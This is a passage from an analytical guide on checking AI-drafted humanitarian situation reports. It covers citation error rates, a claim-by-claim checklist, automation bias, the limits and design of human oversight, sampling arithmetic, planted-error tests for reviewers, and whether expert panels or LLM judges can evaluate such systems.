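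The errors differ in how much harm they can do. The researchers classed 5.1% of citations as incorrect and 4.3% as unnecessary. An unnecessary citation wastes a reviewer's time but misleads nobody. Another 4.5% were inferred, meaning that the claim followed only if the reader interpreted the passages or combined several of them. The remaining errors, 3.0% of citations, were hallucinations. At that rate, a report of 150 claims would contain about five hallucinations, each with a citation that looks like all the others.

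The audit covered only the answers, which came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an older model. It gives no error rate for the summaries that many readers would see first. A smaller check suggests that the result was not specific to this pipeline. Of 150 claims that SmartBook, the earlier prototype, generated with the same Gemini model, 84% had full or partial support.

More recent error rates come from web research tools, which search the internet and write a cited report, rather than from humanitarian drafts. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 94% of links worked and over 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic. But the page supported the facts in the sentence in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. A reviewer who checks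 only that a link opens a page about the right flood would miss most of these failures.

More searching made the citations worse. GPT-5.4's rate of factual support fell from 79% with 2 tool calls, such as web searches, to 17% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers, at the consultancy PwC, used a language model to make these judgements and counted uncertain cases as failures, so the true rates may be higher. Still, connecting an office's tool to more sources may not improve its citations.

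Published rates also depend on how strict the marking is. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites accuracies of 78% to 94% for commercial systems on a benchmark from which Onweller and colleagues also took questions. Whether partial support counts makes a particularly large difference. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of models on biomedical research questions, includes an audit of 4,649 citations to real papers, of which only 37.4% fully supported the claim and 46.7% partly supported it. The same citations could therefore appear 37% or 84% reliable.

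*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter rule for a task close to situation reporting, in which systems write cited reports from news in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. A sentence passes only if every document it cites fully supports it, because a "partial" label does not show which part is unsupported. This is a good rule for reviewers too. None of these studies gives an error rate for a humanitarian draft written by a current model, but they offer no reason to think newer models have made the citation check unnecessary.

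One study offers some help in deciding which sentences to check first. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced mistakes in three open-source research systems to the step that introduced them. Steps that worked on one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sentences sampled. In one of the systems, the step that summarised all the results of a search made mistakes in 62.0%. These mistakes include lost citations as well as invented content, and the model that labelled them agreed with people on only 76% of a sample of 50 sentences. If the pattern holds for situation reports, a sentence that combines several documents is worth checking before one that restates a single passage.

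### The checks in order

The list below starts with figures and dates, because a wrong one can change where aid goes and because Kumar's drafts were weakest there. Personal data comes last only because the reviewer has to screen the final wording. The list draws on UN reporting rules and on the errors described above, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Compare every figure with its source, digit by digit, and recalculate totals and percentages. A model may add the people who need food to those who need health care and count the same family twice. Guidance from OCHA warns that in most cases simple addition does not give the overall number of people in need, and that partners have to agree on it together. If the draft rounds a figure, keep the original number beside it until clearance, so that the clearing officer can see what changed.

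2. Find the as-of date, meaning the date on which the figure was correct. It may be weeks earlier than the date of the document, which may itself be older than the period the report covers. OCHA's *Humanitarian snapshot quality control checklist*, written for one-page graphics, tells staff to remove old information that is no longer pertinent. An old figure can stay if nobody has a newer one, but the sentence must give its date. Verbs in the present tense need particular care, since "are displaced" turns any old count into a current one.

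3. Check the place and the unit. The UN Department of Peace Operations tells missions to give, where possible, an "exact, uncontroversial location", which rules out a provincial figure under a district heading and requires care with the names of disputed areas. Units cause larger errors. If families average five members, a reader who takes 10,000 displaced families for 10,000 people will underestimate the need by 40,000. The reviewer also has to separate running totals, such as everyone who has received food since January, from the number helped this week.

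4. Identify the organisation that produced the figure, which may not be the one that published the document. According to OCHA, the usual sources for a situation report are clusters, aid organisations, donors, government agencies and its own database of aid funding. Its snapshot checklist prefers government and UN data, then humanitarian partners, and advises against using news media. That is a reasonable default for a population figure, but a poor one where the government is a party to the conflict, as the propaganda in GANNET's Myanmar material showed. The reviewer should therefore ask whether the issuer has an interest in the number.

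5. Open the cited passage and look for every part of the claim, including the number, place, date, group of people and cause. If the passage says that 300 houses collapsed and the draft adds that an aftershock destroyed them, the reviewer has to find a source for the aftershock or delete it. Someone who reads the language of the source should do this, which is how Lawrie and colleagues assigned their assessors. A claim without a citation gets the same treatment as one with a bad citation.

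6. Search for sources that disagree, at least for the figures in the highlights. Last week's report and the latest cluster figures are the obvious places to begin, and OCHA wants no discrepancies between a snapshot and other recent documents. When two figures differ, the reviewer should find out whether they refer to different dates, areas or definitions. If none of these explains the difference, the report can give both figures and name both issuers. An average of the two would be a number that nobody counted. Agreement between documents can mislead as well, because one may have copied the other.

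7. Look for missing topics and groups. This works best if the reviewer writes down the sectors, districts and groups she expects before she opens the draft, since a fluent text tends to set its own agenda. Evaluators of search systems do something similar. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, describe how they split a broad question into narrower ones so that assessors could judge coverage of each. Kumar's 15 categories could serve as a first list, but they have no separate entry for protection, logistics or the uncertainty of figures. Weak spots also change between emergencies. Under one judge, the drafts covered displacement much less well than professional reports on Idai, but not on Irma. A gap is not always a mistake, however. Professional reports on the three main events scored only 0.71 to 0.85, partly because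 short updates leave things out on purpose.

8. Compare the wording with the source's own degree of certainty. "Officials fear that up to 200 people died" must not become "200 people died". Some tools try to handle this themselves. *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (2026) describes a prompt that instructs the model to report what people are claiming and where there is uncertainty. Its evaluation tests whether the uncertainty ratings change the report, not whether they are right, so a reviewer still has to find the basis for a word such as "unconfirmed". Names and terms need checking too. Peacekeeping staff follow the spelling and terminology of the Secretary-General's published reports as far as possible, which spares the reviewer from settling a political argument at midnight.

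9. Remove personal data. After a spot check, Kumar withheld the text of the drafts because models can repeat phone numbers and email addresses from crisis posts. Deleting a name may not be enough, since "the only midwife" in a small village identifies one woman. The reviewer has to look at the citations as well. The ISI system displays the original paragraph with each citation, so a private number could disappear from the text and remain one click away. OCHA's revised Data Responsibility Guidelines set a minimum standard for its own offices, and other organisations need to know which rules apply to them.

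### A supported claim that misleads

Suppose a draft covering 10 to 16 March contains the claim "In Northern District, 62,000 people are displaced" and cites a charity's bulletin. The link works, and the figure matches the one in the bulletin, which contains the sentence "Some 62,000 people are displaced in Northern District, the district authority reports."

The draft presents a count from before the reporting period as the current situation. The authority finished the count on 2 March, and the charity repeated it in a bulletin published on 4 March. Since the count, the river has fallen and the main road has reopened, so many people may have gone home. The place and unit are correct, because the authority counted individual people across the whole district. The report should name the authority as the issuer, because the charity only repeated its number.

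The claim then passes the citation check because the cited passage states every part of it. An audit like the ISI Foundation's would count it as fully supported. Some of the 76.4% of claims that audit found fully supported may have been out of date, and the annotators had no reason to check for that, so the figure is not an accuracy rate.

When the reviewer searches for other sources, she finds that a shelter agency counted 23,500 displaced people in the district on 14 March. The agency counted only people in schools and camps, while the district authority's older number also included people staying with relatives. Replacing the old number with the new one would therefore make it look as though displacement had fallen by more than half. The other 38,500 people may have gone home, moved in with relatives, or split between the two. She calls the authority and learns that it has no newer total.

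The draft doesn't mention people staying with relatives, so she adds them. She also deletes a shelter manager's mobile number, which the model had copied from the bulletin into the next sentence. The corrected passage reads:

"The district authority counted 62,000 displaced people in Northern District on 2 March and has no newer total. On 14 March, a shelter agency counted 23,500 people in schools and camps. Its count does not include people staying with relatives."

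This version is longer and less striking than the original, but a coordinator who reads it knows how many people were in the shelters on 14 March and that someone still has to find out about the rest.

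## Giving reviewers the time and independence to find errors

To correct that one claim about displacement, the reviewer opened a bulletin, found a second count and telephoned the district authority. A long draft can contain nearly 200 claims, and nothing marks the ones that need a phone call. Research on people who check machine output gives some reasons to doubt that a reviewer assigned to a checkpoint will find the errors.

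### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it leaves out. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in medicine. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* separates commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, from omission errors, in which they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. A reviewer makes a commission error if she approves a figure of 48,000 displaced people when the source on her desk gives 4,800. She makes an omission error if a colleague told her about suspected cholera that morning and she doesn't ask why the draft omits it.

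Wrong advice can greatly reduce accuracy, even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Because the researchers made up the suggestions, the experiment measures how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how often a real product misleads them.

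Experience helped more in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI marked aneurysms that were not there, inexperienced readers classed 23.3% of readings as unremarkable, down from 63.3% without the false marks. Very experienced readers classed 63.3% as unremarkable in both cases. The study had only nine readers, and each experience group contributed just 30 readings with the false marks and 30 without.

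Omissions are harder to study because there is no wrong sentence to point to. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* and other reviews report good detection rates for errors that researchers planted in a text. But *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, warns that missing content may be particularly difficult to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* found 117 errors in 800 consecutive reports, and omission was the most common type.

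### Experiments on people who check model output

None of the recent experiments below involved humanitarian staff or tested a situation report. The closest task is in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which asked 2,784 people in the United States to check suggested figures for carbon dioxide emissions against tables in company reports. This is much like checking a displacement figure against a table from a cluster. The researchers randomly varied whether participants had to supply a correction when they flagged an error and whether they could earn a bonus for accuracy.

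Having to supply the correction made people more likely to accept wrong figures. If the software demands a replacement figure and a new citation before it accepts an objection, reviewers will probably object less often, so they should be able to flag a claim with one click and leave the repair until later or to a colleague. The bonus had no consistent effect. Attitude to AI, which the researchers had measured a week earlier, was the best predictor of performance, and people sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than people who favoured automation. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so this doesn't prove that making a reviewer more sceptical would make her more accurate, but it is a reason not to give the review to the person who championed the tool.

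Citations help only people who open them. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every platform. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction stayed high even with systems whose references were less accurate. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found a similar rate, with 24 checks in 96 cases where an answer had a single citation. People who checked more also trusted the answers less, though the analysis can't show which came first. An analyst told to open every source would surely check more often than a member of the public using a chatbot, but an office that only displays citations has no reason to assume that anyone opens them.

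Checking sources helps, but not always. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) recorded 11 instances in which people answered correctly after ChatGPT gave them a wrong answer, and they had checked sources in 7 of these. In 4 of the 30 instances in which people checked sources, they still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer.

Editing an AI draft protects against errors less than it appears to. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) studied beginners who edited AI drafts of audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what a video shows. A usable draft could help them recover obvious omissions, but most editors kept some of the subtle errors, and the draft's wording influenced how they described a scene. One participant changed "chili sauce" to "ketchup" when the video showed only a red sauce. "Chili sauce" came from the video's online description,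 which the model had received but the editing screen did not show. Reviewers of a situation report need to see everything the model received, or they may replace a supported detail with a guess.

A smooth draft may also attract fewer changes. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers edited scientific abstracts without knowing who had written them, and they changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI-written ones. In a newsroom case study, *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), journalists on a deadline used an AI tool to prepare short news videos and filmed them with 15 major errors and 19 minor ones. The tool had introduced 11 of the major errors and 15 of the minor ones. The study doesn't report how many of the tool's errors the journalists removed, so these counts don't give a detection rate. They still suggest that an office should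 have someone who didn't work on the draft read it before release.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a way to make reviewers think harder. They gave 214 people in Britain and the United States five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained one planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Before giving their final verdict, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, and others did both or neither.

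The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing the mental effort that participants reported. Participants nevertheless found the "what if" exercise more helpful, so reviewers' opinions are a poor guide to which safeguard works. Combining the two exercises may have been useless or even harmful. The errors were in the plans, so the result applies more to a flawed list of topics than to a wrong digit. An analyst reading the topics for a flood report could ask whether they were chosen on the assumption that a district with no documents has no needs.

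### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Green (2021) concluded in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people cannot reliably do what oversight rules require. He surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms, such as software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result. The most demanding documents require "meaningful" oversight, which means people must understand how the algorithm works, be free to override it and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

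Green argues that letting people override an algorithm, explaining how it works, and training or instructing them to verify its output do not reliably improve decisions. American judges are free to depart from risk scores, and they often do so to detain people whom the algorithm would release. Explanations can increase trust in an algorithm's wrong recommendations, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct at three times the true rate, although nobody had told them to follow the system.

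Green's second argument is that requiring human oversight makes a faulty tool look safe, so an agency may adopt it with less scrutiny and frontline staff get blamed for its mistakes. He therefore wants agencies to justify each high-stakes algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to wait for public review and approval before using it. If people would have to override an algorithm constantly, he thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it. Data Friendly Space promises that expert analysts keep GANNET's output accurate and free of bias, but gives no measurement of how many errors they catch, so this is the kind of assurance Green distrusts.

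The opposing view is that oversight fails when organisations do it badly. Mahanta and Johnson distinguish "structural authority", the right to overrule the system, from "substantive competence", and argue that authority without competence turns review into a formality. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy warns that people tend to trust AI output, especially under pressure, and recommends training them to question it. On this view, reviewers can find errors if they know the subject, have enough time and can stop a report without harming their careers.

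Medicine offers some support. According to *For the record*, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers working after an AI's first opinion with those working after a person's. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. People can evidently be more suspicious of a machine than of a colleague. But pairing readers with the AI was less accurate overall (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen setting.

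Much of the disagreement depends on whether the overseer can check the answer. A reviewer can check a figure by opening the bulletin it came from, whereas a judge can't look up whether a defendant will commit a crime next year. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify. Most of the research Green relies on concerns predictions and scores, so it probably understates what a competent reviewer can do with a cited claim. His argument is stronger for omissions, which have no cited passage to check, and for any reviewer who has ten minutes to check 190 claims. He is also right to put the burden of proof on the organisation. His public approval procedure has no obvious equivalent in an aid agency during an emergency, but an agency can still measure whether its reviewers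 find errors before relying on their reviews.

### How long a full check takes

Answers in the audit by Decostanzi and colleagues averaged about 7.6 claims, so a report of 25 answers contains about 190 claims. Suppose the reviewer spends two minutes on each, long enough to open the source, find the passage and compare the figure, place and date, but not to telephone anyone:

190 × 2 minutes = 380 minutes, or 6 hours 20 minutes

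At one minute per claim, the check still takes more than three hours, and at five minutes it takes nearly 16 hours. The two-minute figure is an assumption, since nobody has published timings for this work in a humanitarian office. For comparison, *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit one draft note.

A reviewer without six hours might check a random sample instead. Suppose that 3% of claims are fabricated, close to the share of hallucinated citations in the audit, that errors are independent of one another, and that the reviewer recognises every fabrication she checks. The chance that any one claim is sound is 0.97. The chance that 20 claims are all sound is 0.97 multiplied by itself 20 times, which is about 0.54. Therefore:

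chance of finding at least one fabrication = 1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 0.46

For a 95% chance, she has to check at least 99 claims, because 0.97^99 is just under 0.05. The table applies the same assumptions to a report of 190 claims, which would contain five or six fabrications on average.

| Claims checked | Time at two minutes each | Chance of finding at least one fabrication | Average share of fabrications left unchecked |
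|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 minutes | 46% | 89% |
| 50 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 78% | 74% |
| 99 | 3 hours 18 minutes | 95% | 48% |
| 190 | 6 hours 20 minutes | 99.7% | 0% |

The last column matters most to someone about to approve a report. After more than three hours, the reviewer has very probably found at least one fabrication, but on average nearly half of the fabrications are still in claims she hasn't checked. Sampling can therefore show that a draft is bad without finding all the fabrications that need to be removed.

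Reviewers also miss some of the fabrications they check. If a reviewer recognises only 80% of them, the chance of finding at least one by checking 20 claims falls to about 38%. A 95% chance requires checking 124 claims, which takes more than four hours.

The assumption of independence can fail too, because one document with the wrong country label can make a dozen claims wrong at once. If nine reports in ten contain no fabrications and the tenth has them in 30% of its claims, the average is still 3%, but a random sample of 20 claims from the tenth report will almost certainly include at least one fabrication. A reviewer who checks only the first 20 claims will miss the fabrications if they are all in a later section. Reviewers should therefore use a random number generator to choose claims from the whole report.

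### Deciding which claims to check

When time is limited, the reviewer should check every figure and every other claim that could move resources, such as a reported outbreak, a closed road, or a statement that no agency is working in a district. The reviewer should then sample the rest. If 60 of the 190 claims fall into the first group, checking them takes two hours, and checking a sample of 20 from the other 130 takes 40 minutes.

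The office has to decide beforehand what happens if the sample contains a fabrication. Correcting only that claim isn't enough, because the unchecked claims may contain others. Checking the 110 claims outside the sample takes another 3 hours 40 minutes, and if 3% of claims are fabricated, nearly half of all drafts would require it. If the office doesn't have that time, it can publish only the passages it has verified. It could also ask for a shorter draft. Eight answers would contain about 60 claims, which one person can check in two hours.

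This is one way to match the depth of review to the stakes. Mahanta and Johnson propose something similar for whole outputs, with a light check for obvious errors in background material and deeper review for anything that informs how aid is allocated. They write that GANNET installations can route output to different levels of oversight, but give no results. In a situation report, it makes more sense to set the level of review for each claim, because a background paragraph may contain a population figure that a donor copies.

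The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's criteria for closer checking are too broad to help with this choice because they include findings about affected populations and fast-moving contexts, which covers almost everything in a situation report. Its guide also says that acting on a flawed finding is always worse than spending the time to check it. That can't be true of every claim in a report that people need by the evening, because a late report can also do harm. Another criterion, that a finding seems surprising or suspiciously neat, is more useful as a reason to add a claim to the random sample.

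Listing the expected sectors, districts and groups before she opens the draft may also protect the reviewer from the kind of influence that the draft narration had in the audio description study. Nobody appears to have tested this on situation reports. The list won't be much use unless she has followed the emergency through calls or partners' reports, and not only through last week's draft from the same tool.

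### Measuring whether reviewers find errors

An office can test its reviewers by planting errors in drafts. A colleague changes a few details, such as turning 4,800 into 48,000, moving a date back a month or deleting the only paragraph on cholera, and keeps a list of the changes. After the review, she counts how many the reviewer found and restores the text. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test of this kind by Gertz and colleagues, who used 200 radiology reports with planted errors. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors, and attending physicians and residents found 80.0%. GPT-4, an early language model, found 82.7%, so software could add a further check, but the office would need to test it in the same way.

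Planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are. The study of emergency radiology reports used more errors in its test sets than occur in daily practice, and people who know that a text is full of mistakes probably read it with more care. An office should therefore plant a few errors at a time, on days the reviewer can't predict, and include deletions so that it tests for omissions as well as commission errors. It will also need to collect results over time before judging a reviewer. If she finds 16 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

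The share of planted errors that reviewers find can be used to estimate roughly how many real errors remain. If reviewers find 80% of the planted errors and eight real ones, the draft probably contained about ten real errors (8 ÷ 0.8), so about two remain. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.

Recording what reviewers change takes less work, because software can compare the draft with the published text. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that 529 of the 919 messages clinicians sent began from an AI draft, and that in 43% of those the clinicians used more than 10% of the suggested text. Those clinicians were clearly not approving drafts unread, but the figures don't show whether their changes made the replies more accurate. A change can be wrong, as it was when the beginner wrote "ketchup". Green, discussing guidance that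 treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a warning sign, points out that people often override good advice, so a higher rate of changes is not necessarily an improvement. The office should sort changes into figures, dates, sources, restored omissions and style, and set no quota for them.

The tool's known error rate is a better benchmark. In the ISI audit, almost 18% of claims had no support from their citations. A random sample of 20 claims from a similar tool should contain three or four unsupported claims, and only about one sample in 50 would contain none. If a reviewer finds no unsupported claims week after week, either the tool is much better than the one audited or the reviewer isn't opening the sources.

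| Practice | Cost | Sign that it has become a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Check every figure and every claim that could move resources | About two hours for 60 claims | Approval comes sooner than anyone could have opened the sources |
| Sample the other claims | 40 minutes for 20 claims, and much longer if one is fabricated | The reviewer chooses the sample herself, or finds errors and the office publishes the rest unchecked |
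| Match depth to stakes | A senior analyst's time to set the levels, and more errors in lightly checked passages | Claims move to the lighter level as the deadline approaches |
| Form a view before reading the draft | Perhaps 15 minutes, and a reviewer who follows the emergency independently | The reviewer's list repeats the draft's headings |
| Plant known errors | A colleague's time, and the risk of publishing a planted error | Reviewers know the test days, or the test contains only obvious slips |
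| Track changes | Software to compare versions, and a few minutes to sort the changes | Almost every change concerns style |

Managers should use these measures to examine the working conditions before they judge the reviewer. If she finds most planted errors on a quiet day but few when the deadline is an hour away, she is competent but short of time. Requiring a second signature under the same deadline wouldn't fix that. The office can shorten the report or move the deadline. If neither is possible, it should follow Green's advice and stop using the tool for that report.

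## Using expert feedback to correct and test the system

When a reviewer finds an error in a draft, she usually fixes it only in that report. The software will write next week's draft from many of the same documents with the same settings, so it may repeat the mistake. The correction's effect on later reports depends on what the office does with it.

### Three uses of feedback

An office can use its experts' feedback to correct a report, to change the system that drafts the reports, or to measure how good the drafts are. Correcting a report takes someone who knows the right answer and can give it before the deadline. Changing the system takes several examples of the same error and a developer who can trace the cause. Measuring quality takes a fair sample of drafts, including those nobody complained about, and judges who had no part in designing the system.

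Feedback collected for one purpose can mislead an office that uses it for another. Suppose reviewers corrected 40 of the 1,000 claims in last month's reports. That doesn't mean the error rate is 4%, because the reviewers checked the important figures closely and didn't check many of the other claims. In a busier month they would check less and make fewer corrections, and the tool would appear to have improved. Similarly, a developer who adjusts a prompt until it handles ten known errors needs to test it on new drafts, because handling those ten isn't evidence that the tool now works.

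Decostanzi and colleagues used the same five experts to shape the ISI Foundation's system and to evaluate it. The experts helped by asking for questions that were concrete, urgent and free of politics, and by adding urgency to the criteria for judging them. But people who helped design a tool are less independent judges of it than outsiders would be. The experts also may not have foreseen that their request to avoid politics would become a fixed rule in the question filter, which could reject a question about a fuel blockade. Before turning an expert's general preference into a setting, an office should test it on a few emergencies the expert didn't have in mind.

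### From one correction to a lasting change

Mahanta and Johnson report that analysts at Data Friendly Space edited GANNET SituationHub drafts by hand before publication and dealt with isolated errors as they arose. The analysts documented recurring errors and passed them to the technical team, which changed the prompts, sources or configuration. The switch to governorates, for example, should have spared analysts from separating Gaza and the West Bank by hand in every draft. Mahanta and Johnson don't report how long such fixes took or whether the errors came back.

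This division is difficult to apply because a recurring error looks isolated the first time. If three analysts each correct one wrong country label in the same month, each sees only one error. Someone will notice the pattern only if all three record what they changed, so the record has to include small corrections.

The report on Northern District shows how the rest of the process could work. The draft presented a 2 March count of 62,000 displaced people as current, and the reviewer added the date. The charity's bulletin is still in the document collection, so the next draft may repeat the undated number. She logs the original sentence, her correction, the source and the type of error. After a month, the log contains nine old figures from four districts that had been presented as current.

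The developer looks at the passages the model received and finds that the software had often cut off the date, because it splits documents every four sentences. Instructing the model to date every figure would therefore not be enough. He attaches each document's publication date to its passages and generates the nine drafts again, along with several that had been correct. The reviewer then finds that the model has given the bulletin's date, 4 March, as the date of the count. Without this second check, the office would have replaced a missing date with a wrong one. The developer adds the neighbouring sentences to each passage as well, and this time the dates are right.

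The World Bank's *Reviewer Feedback System* is a useful model for the log. It documents software in which experts review model-written explanations of unusual values in economic data. Reviewers approve or reject each item or mark it for further review. They can also rate the classification, the explanation and the evidence separately, and suggest a better classification. A log for situation reports could likewise include separate ratings for the figure, date, place, citation and wording, because a wrong number and a wrong citation point to different faults.

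An office that saves only the published text loses most of its reviewers' feedback. If the published reports improve, it can't tell whether the tool has got better or the reviewers are working harder. When an analyst leaves, nobody may remember that one ministry counts households instead of people. Comparing the draft with the final text shows what a reviewer changed but not why. She may have deleted a sentence because it was false, because it repeated another one or because it put someone in danger, so the log needs a brief reason for each change. It also needs to include the claims she checked and found correct, because the office can't calculate an error rate without the total number checked.

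An office shouldn't copy the way the World Bank's design handles repeat reviews. A second review of an item replaces the first, which lets a reviewer change her mind without creating duplicates. But if two experts disagree, the later verdict erases the earlier one, and the listed fields don't include the reviewer's name, even though the documentation recommends measuring agreement between reviewers. Keeping both verdicts would show which questions the office's own experts answer differently.

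### What the expert panels found

Three experts rated 150 of the ISI system's questions on Hurricane Beryl in Jamaica, the Israel-Hamas war and the conflict in Sudan. They found 84.7% relevant and 76.4% urgent. The expert who found the fewest questions relevant (72.7%) marked more as urgent than the expert who found the most relevant (74.5% against 70.9%), which suggests that no one expert was simply stricter than the others.

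To learn whether experts apply a criterion in the same way, researchers have them rate the same items and measure inter-rater agreement. The plain percentage of matching answers can mislead, because two people who call almost everything relevant will usually match whether or not they can recognise an irrelevant question. The most common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

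A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two experts rate 15 questions. Both call 12 of them relevant. Of the other three, the first expert calls two relevant and the second calls the remaining one relevant. They agree on 12 of 15, or 80%. Overall, the first expert has called 14 relevant and the second 13, so chance alone would produce this much agreement:

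(14/15 × 13/15) + (1/15 × 2/15) ≈ 0.82

Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about −0.1. The experts agree on four out of five questions, but they never agree that a question is irrelevant.

Many researchers consider kappa too harsh when one answer is this common. Decostanzi and colleagues therefore emphasise an adjusted version, PABAK, which always sets chance agreement at one half for yes-or-no ratings. The two experts in the example would score 2 × 0.80 − 1 = 0.60. The study's real experts scored 0.595 for relevance, 0.563 for importance and 0.510 for urgency, meaning they agreed on roughly 75% to 80% of the questions they shared. Ordinary kappa was lower. PABAK fairly summarises how often the experts agreed, but the lower kappa is the better warning for an office that wants experts to identify bad questions. The experts also shared only 15 questions, and when two people agree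 on 12 of 15, their true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 96%.

A second panel, made up of four UNICEF analysts and a technical specialist from Data Friendly Space, compared reports from the ISI system, SmartBook and a simpler summariser without knowing which system had produced which. The experts rated the ISI system highly for depth and for combining information from several sources, but gave none of the three particularly strong ratings for reliability. The panel had little reason to be hostile, since Data Friendly Space had supplied the documents and one of the researchers has a UNICEF affiliation. Its doubts about reliability are therefore more informative than its praise, and they fit the results of the citation audit.

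Three of four experts preferred the ISI system overall. The paper does not explain why the fifth expert's ranking is missing. If four people chose among three systems at random, a given system would receive at least three votes about one time in nine, so the result is encouraging but could easily be due to chance.

In the peacebuilding study by Nemkova and colleagues, the two senior UNDP staff answered seven yes-or-no questions about each report, such as whether it avoided repetition, and then compared reports in pairs. Their agreement (kappa) was between 0.50 and 0.61 on the yes-or-no questions, but between 0.26 and 0.52 on the comparisons. For some groups of reports, it fell to 0.12 when they chose which of two reports was more accurate or more complete. The paper's text attributes one set of preferences to the choice of model, while its table appears to attribute them to the choice of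 prompt, so these results can't guide the choice of either. The experts were clearer about the reports' faults, giving both models low marks for repetition and irrelevant material.

The ISI study's annotators agreed much more when they checked whether passages supported claims, with agreement of 0.90 for citation precision and 0.81 for citation recall. Two people can check support by reading the same few sentences, whereas their urgency ratings depend on what each knows about the emergency. An office that wants consistent urgency ratings has to define an urgent need first, for instance as one that will cause deaths or serious harm within two weeks.

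Small panels are good at finding problems. One expert is enough to spot a question that doesn't belong, such as the one about cash-for-work safety. The ISI panel also suggested timelines, severity indicators and better control over length. But five people can't reliably rank two similar systems or rule out rare errors. If a panel reads 15 reports and finds no serious error, up to 18% of the tool's reports could still contain one (95% confidence, assuming the panel would notice any serious error).

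### Whether a model can replace the panel

An LLM judge could score every draft every week, which no panel of senior humanitarian staff has time to do. Decostanzi and colleagues conclude that automated evaluation can be a "credible and scalable proxy for expert review". In one of the tests behind this conclusion, a model judged whether answers were relevant and agreed with people on 70.1% of them. Its precision was 69.5% and its recall was 97.1%, which gives a combined F1 score of 81.0%.

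These figures are less impressive than they look. The following arithmetic is not in the paper, and it assumes that precision and recall refer to the answers labelled "relevant". Let r be the share of answers that people found relevant. The judge approved 97.1% of these, or 0.971r. Since only 69.5% of its approvals were right, it approved 0.971r ÷ 0.695 = 1.397r in total, of which 0.426r were wrong. It also wrongly rejected 0.029r. Together these errors have to equal the 29.9% of answers on which the judge and people disagreed:

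0.426r + 0.029r = 0.299, so r ≈ 0.66

For every 100 answers, the result is roughly:

| | Judge approved | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| People found relevant (66) | 64 | 2 |
| People found not relevant (34) | 28 | 6 |

The judge rejected only about 18% of the answers that people rejected. A program that approved every answer would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 66% and an F1 of about 79%, and the judge's F1 was less than two points higher. The judge's kappa would be about 0.19, compared with about 0.45 for the question filter, which is clearly better.

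The 66% also conflicts with the paper's statement that annotators found 86.3% of answers relevant. If that figure applied here, approving every answer would achieve a precision of 86.3%, higher than the judge's 69.5%. The published margin of error is also too narrow for a sample of 130 answers, so the judge may have scored a different set. Neither possibility would make the F1 score good evidence for replacing experts. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the answers, and if it was also the judge, as it was for the questions, it was evaluating its own output.

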